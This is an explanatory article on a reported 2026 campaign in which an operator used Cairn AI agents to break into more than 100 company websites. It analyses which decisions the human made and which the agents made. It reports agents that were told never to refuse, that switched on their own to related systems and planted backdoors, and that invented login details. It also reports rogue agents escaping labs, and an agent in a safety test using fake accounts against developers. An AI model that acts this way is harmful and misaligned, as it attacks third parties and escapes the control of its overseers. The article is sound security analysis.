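# How a Chinese-speaking hacker and AI agents divided the work of breaking into more than 100 company websites in autumn 2026

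## What was reported, and by whom

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and the agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The cybersecurity company NorForge found the campaign and published its account on 19 October 2026, the same day the news agency Reuters reported it. Satter (2026) wrote in the Reuters story, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, that the hacker "did almost none of the work" and left the agents to spend hours probing each site. Whether that description is fair depends on what the hacker decided beforehand and what the agents decided during the attacks, and the public evidence on both comes from very few sources.

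An AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Anthropic, an American one, make such models. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to work towards a goal through a series of actions. The model picks a step, such as opening a web page. The surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This repeats until the model marks the goal as reached or somebody stops the agent. Companies that run models measure and bill their use in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent that works for a day reads and writes a great many tokens, so NorForge estimated the campaign's cost from them.

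Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Criminals can use the same software and take the same steps without permission, and both testers and criminals use much of the software in this case.

### How NorForge came to look

The reporting began with another campaign, which the Israeli firm Gambit Security described on 22 September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026). The report, by Eyal Sela, the firm's director of threat intelligence, said that an operator had been attacking online retailers since July with three open-source AI tools, including Cairn, which anyone may download, use and alter. Gambit had got hold of a server where the operator kept working files, and used them to reconstruct the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September alone the operator launched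 105 attack projects in Cairn, and Gambit counted at least 27 companies compromised to some degree. Reuters later put the figure at 25. The operator had also taken at least 600,000 payment card records from two companies.

Sela counted 1,951 messages that a human typed into one of the three tools over 260 sessions, only a few for each target. Gambit found some of the stolen data and confirmed some of the break-ins on the live websites, but for the rest it relied on logs and the agents' own reports. The operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects before anyone could study them. Sela called the findings interim and said they might contain a few errors.

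The mention of Cairn prompted Snorre Fagerland, NorForge's principal threat researcher, to start searching. He has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades. Operators start and follow work in Cairn from a web page called a panel. Around 2 October, Fagerland began finding panels that their operators had left open to anyone. He found a handful at first, and then new ones kept appearing. Some were empty, and some seemed to belong to legitimate testers. After setting those aside, he judged more than 20 likely to be malicious.

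Snorre, who signs with his first name only, could read in the open panels what the operators had asked for and what the agents had reported back, in some cases while the work was still going on. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) sorts much of the activity into clusters, which are groups of panels linked by their contents. The busiest cluster by far is the one Reuters reported on.

Its campaign began on 25 September, three days after Gambit's report and about a week before Fagerland found his first panels, so he cannot have watched that first week as it happened. Fagerland pieced the operations together from tasks and results stored in the panels, according to *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), an account for the Russian site SecurityLab. The Reuters count of attacked sites runs to the end of the week before publication, so the published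 totals cover roughly three weeks.

### What each of them saw

NorForge did not name the victims. An open panel shows the targets, the weaknesses the agents have found in them, and often working passwords, so Fagerland blacked out these details and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down. According to Antipov, NorForge has been working with journalists to notify the companies.

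Reuters, which received Fagerland's report before publication, identified some of the companies by reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity itself. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. When Reuters contacted them, Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses each acknowledged an incident. Cummins said it was investigating a report about a website that an outside vendor runs for it. The other companies Reuters contacted did not respond.

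The two published investigations, by NorForge and Reuters, draw on the same panels, and much of what the panels contain is the agents' own account of how well they did. The Reuters review is therefore a check on whether Fagerland read those records fairly, but a much weaker check on whether the records are true. The public evidence for their truth is the companies' answers and NorForge's inspection of one victim's website. Gambit's report came out before the campaign started, so it can't confirm the records.

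NorForge and Gambit are both security companies, so a frightening finding may help their business. That is no reason to disbelieve them, but it makes independent checking more useful. A news agency looked at the records separately and got some of the victims to confirm what was in them.

### Cairn and its author

Snorre Fagerland describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that moves step by step from a known starting point towards a defined solution. He sees penetration testing as one possible use, and thinks the common description of Cairn as an autonomous penetration-testing engine is not quite accurate. The software's own project page also presents security testing as one use among several, according to 林 (2026), in *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄*, a Taiwanese news report on the disclosure.

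Each task in Cairn is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents on a project write what they have discovered and what they intend to try next in a shared record, which all of them can read in full. A human can add hints to the record while the agents work. This arrangement is not specific to hacking and would suit any problem that takes many small steps to solve, a lot of which lead nowhere.

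Cairn's author is known only by a social media handle, le1xia0. In a post on X shortly before the Reuters story, le1xia0 wrote that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that they did not intend it to be used for harm. le1xia0 acknowledged a list of questions from Reuters but did not immediately answer them, and does not appear to have made a further statement since.

The design that Fagerland describes is consistent with the author's statement, though Reuters calls the platform popular with hackers. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later studied a different set of attacks made with Cairn. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports from that study that the standard text Cairn gives a model tells it never to refuse a task. This instruction may have an innocent purpose,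 since a model that refuses an authorised test is a nuisance to a legitimate tester, but it also removes an obstacle for everyone else. The statement on X covers only what le1xia0 intended, not what the software makes easy.

### The models

Reuters reported that the campaign "appeared" to be using a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Antipov's evidence is the names of the worker processes in the panels, which pointed to a particular DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, working together with Claude Code. The hedge is justified because whoever sets up the software can choose those names, and NorForge had no bills from an AI company to compare them with.

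The word "mixture" also leaves unclear which models were used. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent program for software work, and it lets a model run commands and handle files. It normally runs Anthropic's own Claude models, but users can connect it to models from other companies. The campaign may have used both a DeepSeek model and a Claude model, or a DeepSeek model may have made all the choices while running in Claude Code. Antipov's wording fits the second reading better, and so does Sela's finding that the Cairn attacks in the earlier campaign ran on the same DeepSeek model, but neither is proof. It is therefore uncertain which company's model made the decisions.

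The Reuters story includes no comment from DeepSeek or Anthropic, and neither company appears to have spoken publicly about the campaign since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, is a long account of criminal and other misuse of its models. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before this campaign started.

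### The operator

Nobody has publicly named the hacker. The two investigations identified the hacker's language as Chinese and found a probable motive, but there is some disagreement over whether to describe one person or several.

The operator's very short instruction to the agents was in Chinese, and NorForge lists Chinese as the language of the whole cluster. People write Chinese in many countries, and a person's working language does not establish their nationality or who, if anyone, is paying them.

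Snorre Fagerland judged that the operator wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems to profit from later. He inferred this mostly from the choice of targets. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, left the companies' systems, and neither account describes this operator selling anything. Other hackers whose panels Fagerland read were more clearly after money. One stole a trove of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The hackers behind all the malicious panels seemed financially motivated to him, and he saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored work in any of the panels.

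He sensibly cautioned on that last point that a state's hackers would probably know how to secure a panel, so a collection of unsecured panels is a poor place to look for them. The Unit 42 study suggests he could be right. Zorz reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and that Unit 42 assessed the activity, with moderate confidence, as intelligence collection linked to China. Most of the targets were semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing companies, defence bodies, and human rights and civil society groups. These are very different from online shops, and there is no good reason to apply Unit 42's judgement to the NorForge case.

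The campaign that Gambit described is harder to distinguish from this one. Its operator also wrote in Chinese, targeted online retailers for money, and used Cairn with what seems to have been the same DeepSeek model. Reuters treats the two as separate cases, though the same person could have resumed work a few days after Gambit's report. The resemblance is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the software is free and the models are cheap, so many unrelated people use them in similar ways. The attackers Unit 42 described also wrote in Chinese and ran Cairn partly on DeepSeek models, but they apparently had a different goal.

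Reuters writes throughout of one hacker, while NorForge describes an activity cluster of 14 panels, which it calls "this actor" in some places and "this group" in others. These accounts do not necessarily conflict. The targets, language and instructions in the panels show that they belong together, but not how many people ran them. NorForge's high confidence in the cluster is confidence that the activity is malicious. One person could plausibly have run the whole campaign, given how much of the work went to the agents, but so could a small team. "The operator" is therefore best read as whoever set the agents going, whether one person or a few.

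## What the human decided

The operator could shape the attacks by setting a goal, giving guidance and supervising. Setting a goal means choosing whom to attack and what the agents should achieve there. Guidance is advice, written before the work starts, on how to achieve it. Supervision means following the work as it runs and stepping in to redirect or stop it. Guidance and supervision are optional.

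Advice given during the work counts as supervision because it is much more powerful than instructions written beforehand. By then the operator knows what the agents have found on a particular website and can help when an attack gets stuck.

People who call an attack autonomous usually mean that nobody supervised it. A human may still have supplied its goal and part of its method.

### Choosing the targets

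The clearest evidence of a human decision is the choice of e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland published a task that he considers typical of this operator, and its text describes the targets as shops in those four countries. The agents therefore did not choose the countries or the type of business themselves. Fagerland puts most of the targets in the United States, Japan and Australia, so there were probably fewer in Canada.

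It is less certain why the operator chose these targets. Fagerland infers that the operator wanted lasting access to profit from later. That is sensible, but a hacker who wanted to steal card numbers straight away would pick many of the same shops. If Fagerland is right, the break-ins were only a first stage, and the operator still had to decide what to do with the access.

Not every site attacked was a shop. SharkNinja said that the attack hit a standalone site that held only product support information, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. The operator's list may have contained mistakes. Or the operator may have listed a SharkNinja shop, and the agents may have chosen to move from there to the support site, much as they turned to related systems at one big company that Reuters does not name.

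### The instruction

The operator outlined their preferred tactics in an instruction of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, Claims Journal reports. A hundred Chinese characters come to roughly 60 or 70 words of English, which is very short for an instruction meant to direct a campaign against more than a thousand websites.

An operator who names preferred tactics narrows the agents' choice of approaches, or at least affects what they try first. If told only to break into a site, the agents would have to choose among all the approaches the model has learned about. The preferences are also weak evidence that the operator knew something about hacking. A complete beginner wouldn't have any, but the operator may have copied the text or asked an AI model to write it.

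The instruction was probably general rather than written for a particular attack. NorForge counted more than 1,100 attack projects across the 14 panels, and Fagerland's word "typical" suggests that the operator used much the same text for most of them. If so, the text could not have covered the defences of individual sites, and the agents had to work out how to apply it to each one.

The operator could keep to a hundred characters partly because the model had already learned about computer security in training, and Cairn's author had already written the standard text that the software gives a model. That text included the line Unit 42 found, which tells the model not to refuse tasks.

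To measure how much the preferences helped, a researcher would have to run the same agents against similar sites with only a goal and compare the results. The instruction's length is a poor guide to its importance, because a few words from someone who knows which approaches usually work could save the agents many hours.

### Preparing and supplying the tasks

Snorre Fagerland thinks the operator used "extensive automation" to feed tasks into Cairn, so a program probably created many of the projects without anyone typing them into a panel. The typical task in his report begins with a description of its targets as real shops that have already passed a screening. The shops are in the four countries, their traffic falls between a minimum and a maximum, and a program has checked that a customer can place an order.

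So before an agent looked at any of these sites, a person or a program had collected a long list of shops, dropped those with too little or too much traffic, tested whether the rest were working, and turned what remained into projects.

The size of the campaign makes automation plausible. The 1,100 projects over three weeks average about 50 a day. One person could paste 50 tasks into a web page in an hour or two, but checking the shops by hand would be much slower. At five minutes each, 1,100 shops would take more than 90 hours, not counting any the operator rejected.

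This isn't proven, because Fagerland writes only that the operator "appears" to use automation, and the description of the screening comes from the task. But the operator had little reason to mislead their own agents about which sites were working shops, so the description is probably accurate for most of the sites.

The operator also needed servers for the panels and a way to pay for the models. According to NorForge, the operator seemed to prefer a single hosting company.

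Counting only what happened inside Cairn misses this preparation and so underestimates the human's part, though it is hard to tell by how much. A person must have wanted shops of a certain kind in certain countries, but they may have spent no more than an afternoon on the programs that found those shops, and may have had an AI model write them.

A job the hacker didn't do by hand wasn't necessarily done by an AI agent. A simple program could go down a list and create a project for each entry without making any choices about how to attack.

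AI took over some of the preparation in the campaign that Gambit described. Sela reports that the operator ran an AI testing tool against 138 websites or other systems in late August, and that some of the tool's reports became starting points for attacks in Cairn. Whether AI agents also screened the shops in the NorForge case is unknown.

### Stepping in during an attack

Every agent on a Cairn project can read the hints a human adds, so a one-line hint could redirect the whole project. A human can also stop a project before it reaches its goal.

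It is unknown whether this operator ever added a hint. Fagerland explains hints in Cairn generally, without showing that this operator used them. The instruction that Reuters describes was guidance given in advance. Fagerland's statement that agents could complete an intrusion without human intervention suggests that he saw at least some attacks without hints, but it does not give their number.

The scale of the campaign limited how much a human could supervise. About 50 new projects started each day, and successful attacks typically lasted most of a day, so dozens of projects were probably running at once. One person could have checked on the promising ones and helped with a few, but could not have followed them all closely, though a small team could have done more.

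Logs from the earlier campaign, by contrast, show a human stepping in. Sela counted 1,951 short messages from the human, an average of between seven and eight a session. Most started an attack, gave the agent a general next step, or told it what to do after it had got in. Gambit described the campaign as running "almost entirely unattended", which is defensible for attacks on hundreds of retailers, but few readers would expect that phrase to cover nearly 2,000 typed messages.

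The operator in that campaign typed the messages into a separate AI agent that coordinated the attacks, not into Cairn, so somebody who could see only the Cairn panels might have missed them. Fagerland and Reuters had only panels to go on. Even if those panels contained no hints, the operator in the NorForge case could have steered some of the attacks from another program.

### "Almost none of the work"

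Satter wrote in his own summary that the hacker "did almost none of the work." He attributes a slightly narrower claim to Fagerland, that the hacker outsourced the hacking spree almost entirely to AI. Fagerland's claim is easier to defend because hacking here means probing the sites and breaking into them, while "the work" could also include everything the hacker did to make the campaign possible.

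Satter's line is largely accurate if the work is measured in hours. Suppose the operator spent 100 hours on preparation, which is a high guess for someone with good automation. That is five minutes for each of 1,200 sites, or an hour for each of 100 successful break-ins. The agents spent far longer than an hour on a typical success. Adding time for an occasional hint would barely change the result.

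The operator decided to launch the attacks, chose online shops in four countries as targets, and told the agents which tactics to favour. These decisions may have taken very little time, but they applied to many projects. If the operator had listed hospitals instead of shops, the agents would probably have tried to break into hospitals.

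## What the agents did

Once a project was running, the agents both chose the steps of the attack and carried them out. This was delegation, which differs from ordinary automation, where a person sets the steps in advance and a machine repeats them.

An ordinary automated program, rather than an AI agent, probably screened the shops. If a checkout worked in a way the programmer hadn't foreseen, the program would have failed or returned a wrong result, whereas an AI agent could have looked at the page and tried something else.

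Automation and delegation differ in degree. A programmer can provide for many situations in advance, and for decades testers have used programs that run thousands of fixed checks on a website. An agent can start such a program, so a delegated attack may include much automation. Cairn also combines the two. Its author fixed the cycle in which an agent reads the record, picks a step and writes down the result, but the model chooses each step, on websites the author has probably never seen.

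Evidence that the operator delegated the attacks has to show that the agents made choices, not only that they ran without supervision. A program that backs up a company's files every night also runs without supervision, and nobody thinks it makes decisions. Press accounts tend to skip this distinction. For example, Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) quotes the technology news site The Verge on agents that "mostly operated on their own."

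### What the operator delegated

According to Snorre Fagerland's summary of Cairn, once somebody has given the agents a target and an objective, they investigate the target, search it for weaknesses and try to break in. In his description of a project, the agents also decide what to do next and record the result.

The operator's screening had established only that each site was a working shop with a certain amount of traffic, so the agents had to find out what the site consisted of and which parts to examine.

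The agents decided where to look for weaknesses and which findings were worth pursuing, presumably taking the operator's preferred tactics into account.

The agents then tried to break in through whatever they had found. The operator was probably running too many projects to approve each attempt.

They also wrote down the results, including whether the project had reached its goal.

Software could do much of this before AI agents existed, at least in a rigid way. The campaign is a case of delegation because the agents decided what to try next. They judged as they went along whether a result called for a closer look, a different approach or giving up, which the programmer of an automated attack has to settle in advance. According to 林, they kept going back to the record and planned their next actions from it. The order of the work was therefore loose. The agents learned something about a site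 from a failed attempt to break in, and they could go back to examining it.

Unit 42 has also described a Chinese-speaking attacker who divided the work almost the opposite way. Nobody has publicly linked this attacker to the NorForge campaign. The attacker's AI agent looked for targets and weaknesses, found tools and started attacks without human intervention, but the attacks with confirmed impact were ones the attacker carried out by hand. In the NorForge case, the human side supplied the targets and the agents broke in.

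### The shared record

The agents on a project share a record of what they discover and what they decide to do next. Fagerland calls the discoveries "facts" and the decisions "intents". Cairn can draw the repeated cycles of facts and intents as a diagram of paths, some of which lead nowhere. The intents are good evidence of delegation because each one records a choice that an agent made.

With a shared record, an agent can build on what another agent found hours earlier and avoid ideas that others are already trying.

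Under this arrangement, a Cairn operator does not have to pass findings from the examination of a site to the search for weaknesses, or from that search to the attempt at entry. People often do this kind of relaying when they work with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a technical problem tries its suggestion, copies the error message back into the chat and asks again, so the work stops when that person sleeps. A Cairn attack can continue for most of a day without anyone reading what the agents have found.

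The operator doesn't need to understand the findings either. Someone who relays an AI's suggestions by hand has to know enough to try them and report back sensibly, but a Cairn operator can wait for the result. This lowers the skill an attacker needs, though it is not known how skilled this operator was.

The record probably also helps the agents continue long attacks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long attack produces a lot. If the important findings are in the record, an agent can start afresh and continue from them.

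When agents share findings directly, no person reads each one as it is passed along, so the attacker loses a chance to catch mistakes. If an agent records something false as a fact, the others may spend hours building on it before one of them or the operator notices.

Each record also belongs to a single project, according to Fagerland. Agents attacking one shop could not use it to learn from an attack on another, so they must have repeated a lot of work across more than 1,100 projects. The operator could have carried lessons over by adding any approach that kept succeeding to the instruction. This would have taken a few minutes and helped every later attack, but whether the operator did it is unknown.

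### The intrusion that Reuters describes

The Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal describes one break-in in some detail. The agents began with a big company's main public application and found no weakness in it. They then looked for other systems connected with the company, chose one and found a subtle weakness in it. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had got in.

After the first failure, the agents looked elsewhere, whereas a simple automated attack would probably have stopped and reported that the application seemed sound. Changing course was unremarkable in itself, since human testers do it all the time and a programmer could have built it in as a fixed second step. The later steps are much harder to fix in advance, because they depended on which related systems this particular company had, which of them looked promising and what was wrong with the one the agents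 chose.

The operator may still have contributed to the change, since the preferred tactics could have included trying related systems when attacks on the main site failed. But an instruction written for a thousand shops would not have specified which system to attack at this company or how to get into it.

The detour also means that the operator, who picked the company or at least its website, left the agents to pick the system they reported breaking into. A legitimate tester would normally check that the client's permission covered such a system before touching it, since it may belong to somebody else. It is unknown whether the agents reached the vendor-run website in the Cummins case by a similar detour.

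Some of the agents' apparent ingenuity may have been persistence, since hours of trial and error are probably easier for agents than for people. A human criminal with a thousand other shops on the list might well have given up on this company and moved to the next. These agents didn't need to, because other agents were attacking other shops at the same time.

Fagerland evidently thinks it took more than patience. He told Reuters that some of the agents' techniques had impressed him, and said of this case, "It's not straightforward to come up with solutions like that." He added that it was not "script kiddie stuff," meaning the work of someone who runs other people's attack tools without much idea of how they work.

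His opinion deserves weight because he has long experience and could read what the agents recorded as they worked. But he compared them with the least skilled attackers, so his opinion doesn't show that they match a human expert. He was also impressed by only some of their techniques, and many of the others may have been ordinary.

It is also unclear whether the agents worked out their solution from scratch or recognised a kind of flaw from the model's training data. Knowing which would help predict how well such agents would do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

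### One case out of more than a hundred

A journalist with more than a hundred break-ins to choose from will naturally describe a striking one, and Fagerland probably pointed out those that impressed him. The other break-ins may have been much more routine. Some shops run outdated software with well-known flaws, and a program that only runs fixed checks can find many of those flaws.

If the agents' report was true, one case shows that they could do something like this once, but it is little evidence of how often they did it or how skilled they usually were. Successful attacks typically took around 23 hours, but that doesn't establish that most sites were difficult, because agents can also spend a day on an easy site by trying the wrong things first.

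The objection is weaker against the claim that the operator delegated the attacks. Agents in Cairn choose their next step the same way on easy and hard sites, though the choice matters less on an easy site because several options would work.

The example is also a success. Most of the attacked sites had no reported break-in, and Reuters does not describe any of those failures. The agents may have changed course just as resourcefully on many of them and still failed, or they may have repeated useless steps for hours. To judge their skill properly, a researcher would need to check a random sample of projects, including failures, to see how often changing course helped. The stored projects might allow this, though protecting the victims limits the detail anyone could publish.

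Until someone does that, nobody will know how many of the other break-ins required the agents to change their approach, or whether a few common flaws account for most of them. How the agents' choices varied between sites is also unknown. The agents worked from much the same instruction each time, so they may have started in much the same way on every shop and diverged only when something failed.

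### After the agents got in

Even less is public about what happened after entry. 林 reports that some tasks in the malicious panels stopped once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while others were meant to secure continuing access. It is unclear how many of this operator's projects were of each kind. NorForge checked one task marked as complete, at a large supplier of hardware parts, and found that the backdoor described in the record was still in place, so the agents had apparently done more than find a weakness there.

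Fagerland believes the operator's goal was lasting access. If so, the agents' task may have ended once they had secured it. The campaign was only about three weeks old when Reuters reported it, so the operator may not have gone back to many of the sites.

The operator may instead have given agents further work inside the companies. In the earlier campaign that Gambit described, the human sent the agent some instructions for what to do after it had got in, so the human might be more involved at this stage than during the break-in. No comparable messages are public for this campaign. Deere told Reuters that it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed," according to Satter. That would be consistent with agents stopping once they got in, but Deere is only one of more than 100 companies.

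## How autonomous the agents were

Autonomy is the extent to which the agents, rather than the operator, make the decisions. An operator can keep some decisions in an attack and hand over the rest, so it helps to ask separately who sets the goal, who picks the target, who chooses the next step, who approves that step, who judges whether the attack succeeded, and who uses the result.

| Question | This campaign | Reason |
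|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Human | The operator's tasks stated what the agents should achieve. |
| Who picks the target? | Mixed | The operator chose the shops, but at least once the agents chose which of a company's systems to attack. |
| Who chooses the next step? | Agents | The agents recorded their own decisions, though the operator had named some preferred tactics. |
| Who approves it? | Agents | Neither NorForge nor Reuters describes a human approving steps. |
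| Who judges success? | Agents | The agents reported when a project had reached its goal. |
| Who uses the result? | Not disclosed | Nobody has shown what the operator did with the access. |

The approval entry is the least certain of the three that name the agents. Some agent programs can pause and ask a human before a risky action. It is not publicly known whether this operator used such a setting, so "agents" in that row means only that the agents seem to have acted without asking anyone.

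The entry on success should be read with care, because the agents' own findings lead to the "GOAL MET" label that, according to Snorre, a finished project carries in the panel. The agents therefore judge when the work is done, and the operator, or a criminal who buys the access, finds out later whether the access is any good.

On the whole, the human decided what to do and the agents decided how. People divide lawful work with AI agents in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the model made most of those about how to do it. Those sessions were interactive, so a person could look at the result and give new instructions, whereas the hacker may never have come back to most of the projects.

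Anthropic also found that the model did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Here, one short text led to a day's work on each of more than a thousand sites, but that is very weak evidence of the hacker's expertise, because Cairn keeps its agents working no matter who wrote the instruction.

### Fagerland's claim

Snorre Fagerland told Reuters that his find was real-life evidence that commercially available AI agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. He had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, but said it was now obvious that the technology had advanced beyond that.

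The start is best understood as the moment when the agents receive a target and a goal. The finish is less clear. There is evidence that the agents gained entry and, in at least one case, lasting access. Nobody has shown that agents in this campaign then stole something valuable and turned it into money, so the claim should not include those steps.

It is also a claim about what agents can do, not what they usually do, so one good example would be enough to establish it. In that example, the agents must have chosen the steps without anyone steering them along the way, and the intrusion must really have happened.

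The agents' recorded decisions are good evidence that they chose the steps themselves. Eyal Sela, who wrote Gambit's report on the earlier campaign, doesn't think Cairn's author built a plan of attack into the software. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes him as saying that Cairn "has no internal structuring for cybersecurity" and that this makes a generic tool less predictable. If Sela is right, the model made most of the choices, based on what the agents had found on each site.

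It is much harder to tell whether anybody steered the agents. A hint added in Cairn would have appeared in the records Fagerland read, but steering from another program might not have.

The size of the campaign supports Fagerland's claim less than it seems to, because only the successful attacks matter, and those averaged about five a day. An operator could have spent half an hour on each, but only by picking out the attacks that would succeed while they were still in progress, every day. Some of the break-ins may have had such help, but it is very unlikely that all of them did, and the claim requires only one that did not.

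Watching doesn't count as steering, either. If the operator read the records every evening and changed nothing, the agents still worked without intervention.

Several companies acknowledged incidents, so at least some of the intrusions were probably real, but the total is still in doubt.

A bigger problem is that a single intrusion has to be complex and meet all three conditions, and no break-in in this campaign has public evidence on every point. Reuters describes one complex break-in in detail, but the story does not name the company or mention any confirmation from it, so the evidence that it succeeded is the agents' own report. Deere and SharkNinja did acknowledge incidents, but nobody has published how the agents got into their sites or whether a human helped.

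Fagerland's claim is likely to be true. At least one of the more than a hundred reported break-ins probably qualifies, and he has probably read the records of some that do. Anyone who has not seen those records has to take part of his claim on trust.

His remark about supervision is easier to overinterpret. Agents that can succeed without supervision may still do better with it, and a skilled human might have made some of the failed attacks succeed.

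### Whether choosing the targets counts as intervention

Fagerland's claim that the agents acted "without human intervention" is about a single intrusion, which begins once the agents have a target. It would be false of the whole campaign, because a human chose the shops and the preferred tactics. But choosing a target is different from helping with the intrusion. A company that hires a penetration tester also says which website to attack, and nobody would say that the company helped to break in.

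This reply fully covers the targets, but not the tactics. Advice on how to break in contributes to the break-in, even if it is given a week beforehand. How much it contributes depends on whether it included the idea that worked. If a tactic the operator favoured worked on an easy site at the first attempt, the operator deserves a good part of the credit. In the case Reuters describes, the agents got in through a system the operator had probably never heard of, so the operator's contribution was presumably small.

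The reply also narrows the claim, because a claim that sets aside the choice of targets can't show that AI ran the campaign. Satter calls the development a dramatic boost to the power of a single malicious actor, which seems right, since a person still wants the shops broken into.

### The human's role in other cases

In November 2026 Amazon published an account of a different operation that used Cairn to attack universities in East Asia. Its investigators had found the attacker's Cairn server on 10 September. The server was open to anyone, so they could read its full history of prompts and results. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacker gave the agents a list of servers and a three-word goal. The campaign ran for about 48 hours.

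*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents changed their approach for nearly a full day without a human telling them what to try next. Most of what they tried failed. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's server without success, and another failed attempt took more than six hours. They were just as autonomous during those hours as when they finally got in, because autonomy depends on who makes the decisions, however good or bad those decisions are.

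They got in through a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. Greig reports that CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, said the agents had planned and adjusted their work "without the operator choosing each next step."

This case fills some gaps in the public evidence on the shops. The agents went from examining the software to a first foothold on the server in about 11 minutes, which left very little time for anyone to steer them. The software's maintainers have since fixed the flaw, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, which confirms that the flaw was real. Amazon is still the only public source for how the agents found it. This case is probably better evidence of what agents can do alone than any single break-in that NorForge or Reuters has described.

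The operator then stepped in for one session and, Zorz reports, gave the agents a way into a second university's network and directed them towards other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had got into that network through the flaw the agents had found at the first university. So in this operation the human used the agents' result and picked the next target, but what was done with the results from the shops is still unknown.

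Amazon could see the operator step in during the session because the operator did so through Cairn. If the hacker in the NorForge case had often stepped in this way, Fagerland would probably have noticed.

In June 2026, the research group OALABS described an attacker who was involved far more often. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude Code and with Codex, a similar program from OpenAI. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* quotes the researchers' finding that in many cases he "supplied only vague, low-skill prompts" and left the agent to work out the details. The agent examined the targets, found a way in and checked that it had succeeded.

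He even let the agent help with the final decision about what to do with the results. After each successful break-in, the agent wrote a report estimating in dollars what the stolen data might be worth, and he eventually got it to list ways of making money from the break-ins. The researchers found nothing in the logs to confirm that he made any money.

The attacker seems to have made few of the decisions that required knowledge of hacking, though he had to keep coming back to start sessions and tell the agent what to work on. The agents would therefore score very low on autonomy if it were measured by the absence of human messages. The number of messages is a useful measure of how often the work depends on a human, but it doesn't measure how much the human contributes, because one good hint can contribute more than a hundred messages that amount to "go on." This also applies to the messages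 that Gambit counted in the earlier campaign.

In September 2025, a year before the attacks on the shops, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic judged with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign and that humans had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

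The humans chose the targets, and the AI returned to them at various points for review and further direction. The humans did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, but this included most of the decisions that Anthropic considered critical, so the share of work is a poor guide to who was in charge. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention." The word "substantial" allows for those decisions, but Fagerland's claim has no such qualifier.

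Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, and considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Human review can catch such errors, but when the agents judge their own success, as they did in the attacks on the shops, the errors may go unnoticed until the operator tries to use the access.

Humans made four to six decisions during an attack in 2025, and perhaps none during the attacks in 2026. Models improved a great deal in that year, but the attackers also had different aims. The hacker in the NorForge case may have supervised less partly because each attack mattered less. A spy who has picked thirty organisations has good reason to review the important moves, since a clumsy one could expose the whole operation. A criminal with more than a thousand shops on a list can fail to break into almost any one of them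 without losing much.

In all these cases humans mostly chose the targets, but agents can do some of that too. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes one of Unit 42's cases, in which the agent narrowed a large set of systems down to three and then tried to break into them. That attacker's confirmed successes came from attacks carried out by hand, so handing over more of the decisions did not produce better results in that case.

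### Agents that disobey

As far as anyone can tell, the agents that attacked the shops were doing what their operator wanted. Calling them "autonomous" can suggest that they were out of control, and the Reuters story makes that confusion easy. Under the heading "No supervision needed," Satter moves from agents that work for criminals to rogue agents that major AI companies had released by accident. Those rogue agents hacked their way out of computer labs and broke into government websites, against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

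In a British safety test that summer, several agents also went far outside their assigned task. *KI-agent brukte falske kontoer mot ekte utviklere* (Mehammer, 2026), a report for the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, describes one agent that used fake accounts against real software developers. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, carried out most of these actions.

Autonomy is different from disobedience. An agent may do exactly what its operator asked while working alone for a day, or do something forbidden even under close supervision. An operator can also keep control of an agent that works alone. The hacker could have stopped any Cairn project, whether or not they ever looked at it.

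The distinction makes little difference to a shop with an intruder on its server, but it matters a lot for prevention. Training agents to stay within their instructions should make accidents like those in the British test rarer. It would not have protected the shops, because the agents were instructed to break into them and would have had to refuse.

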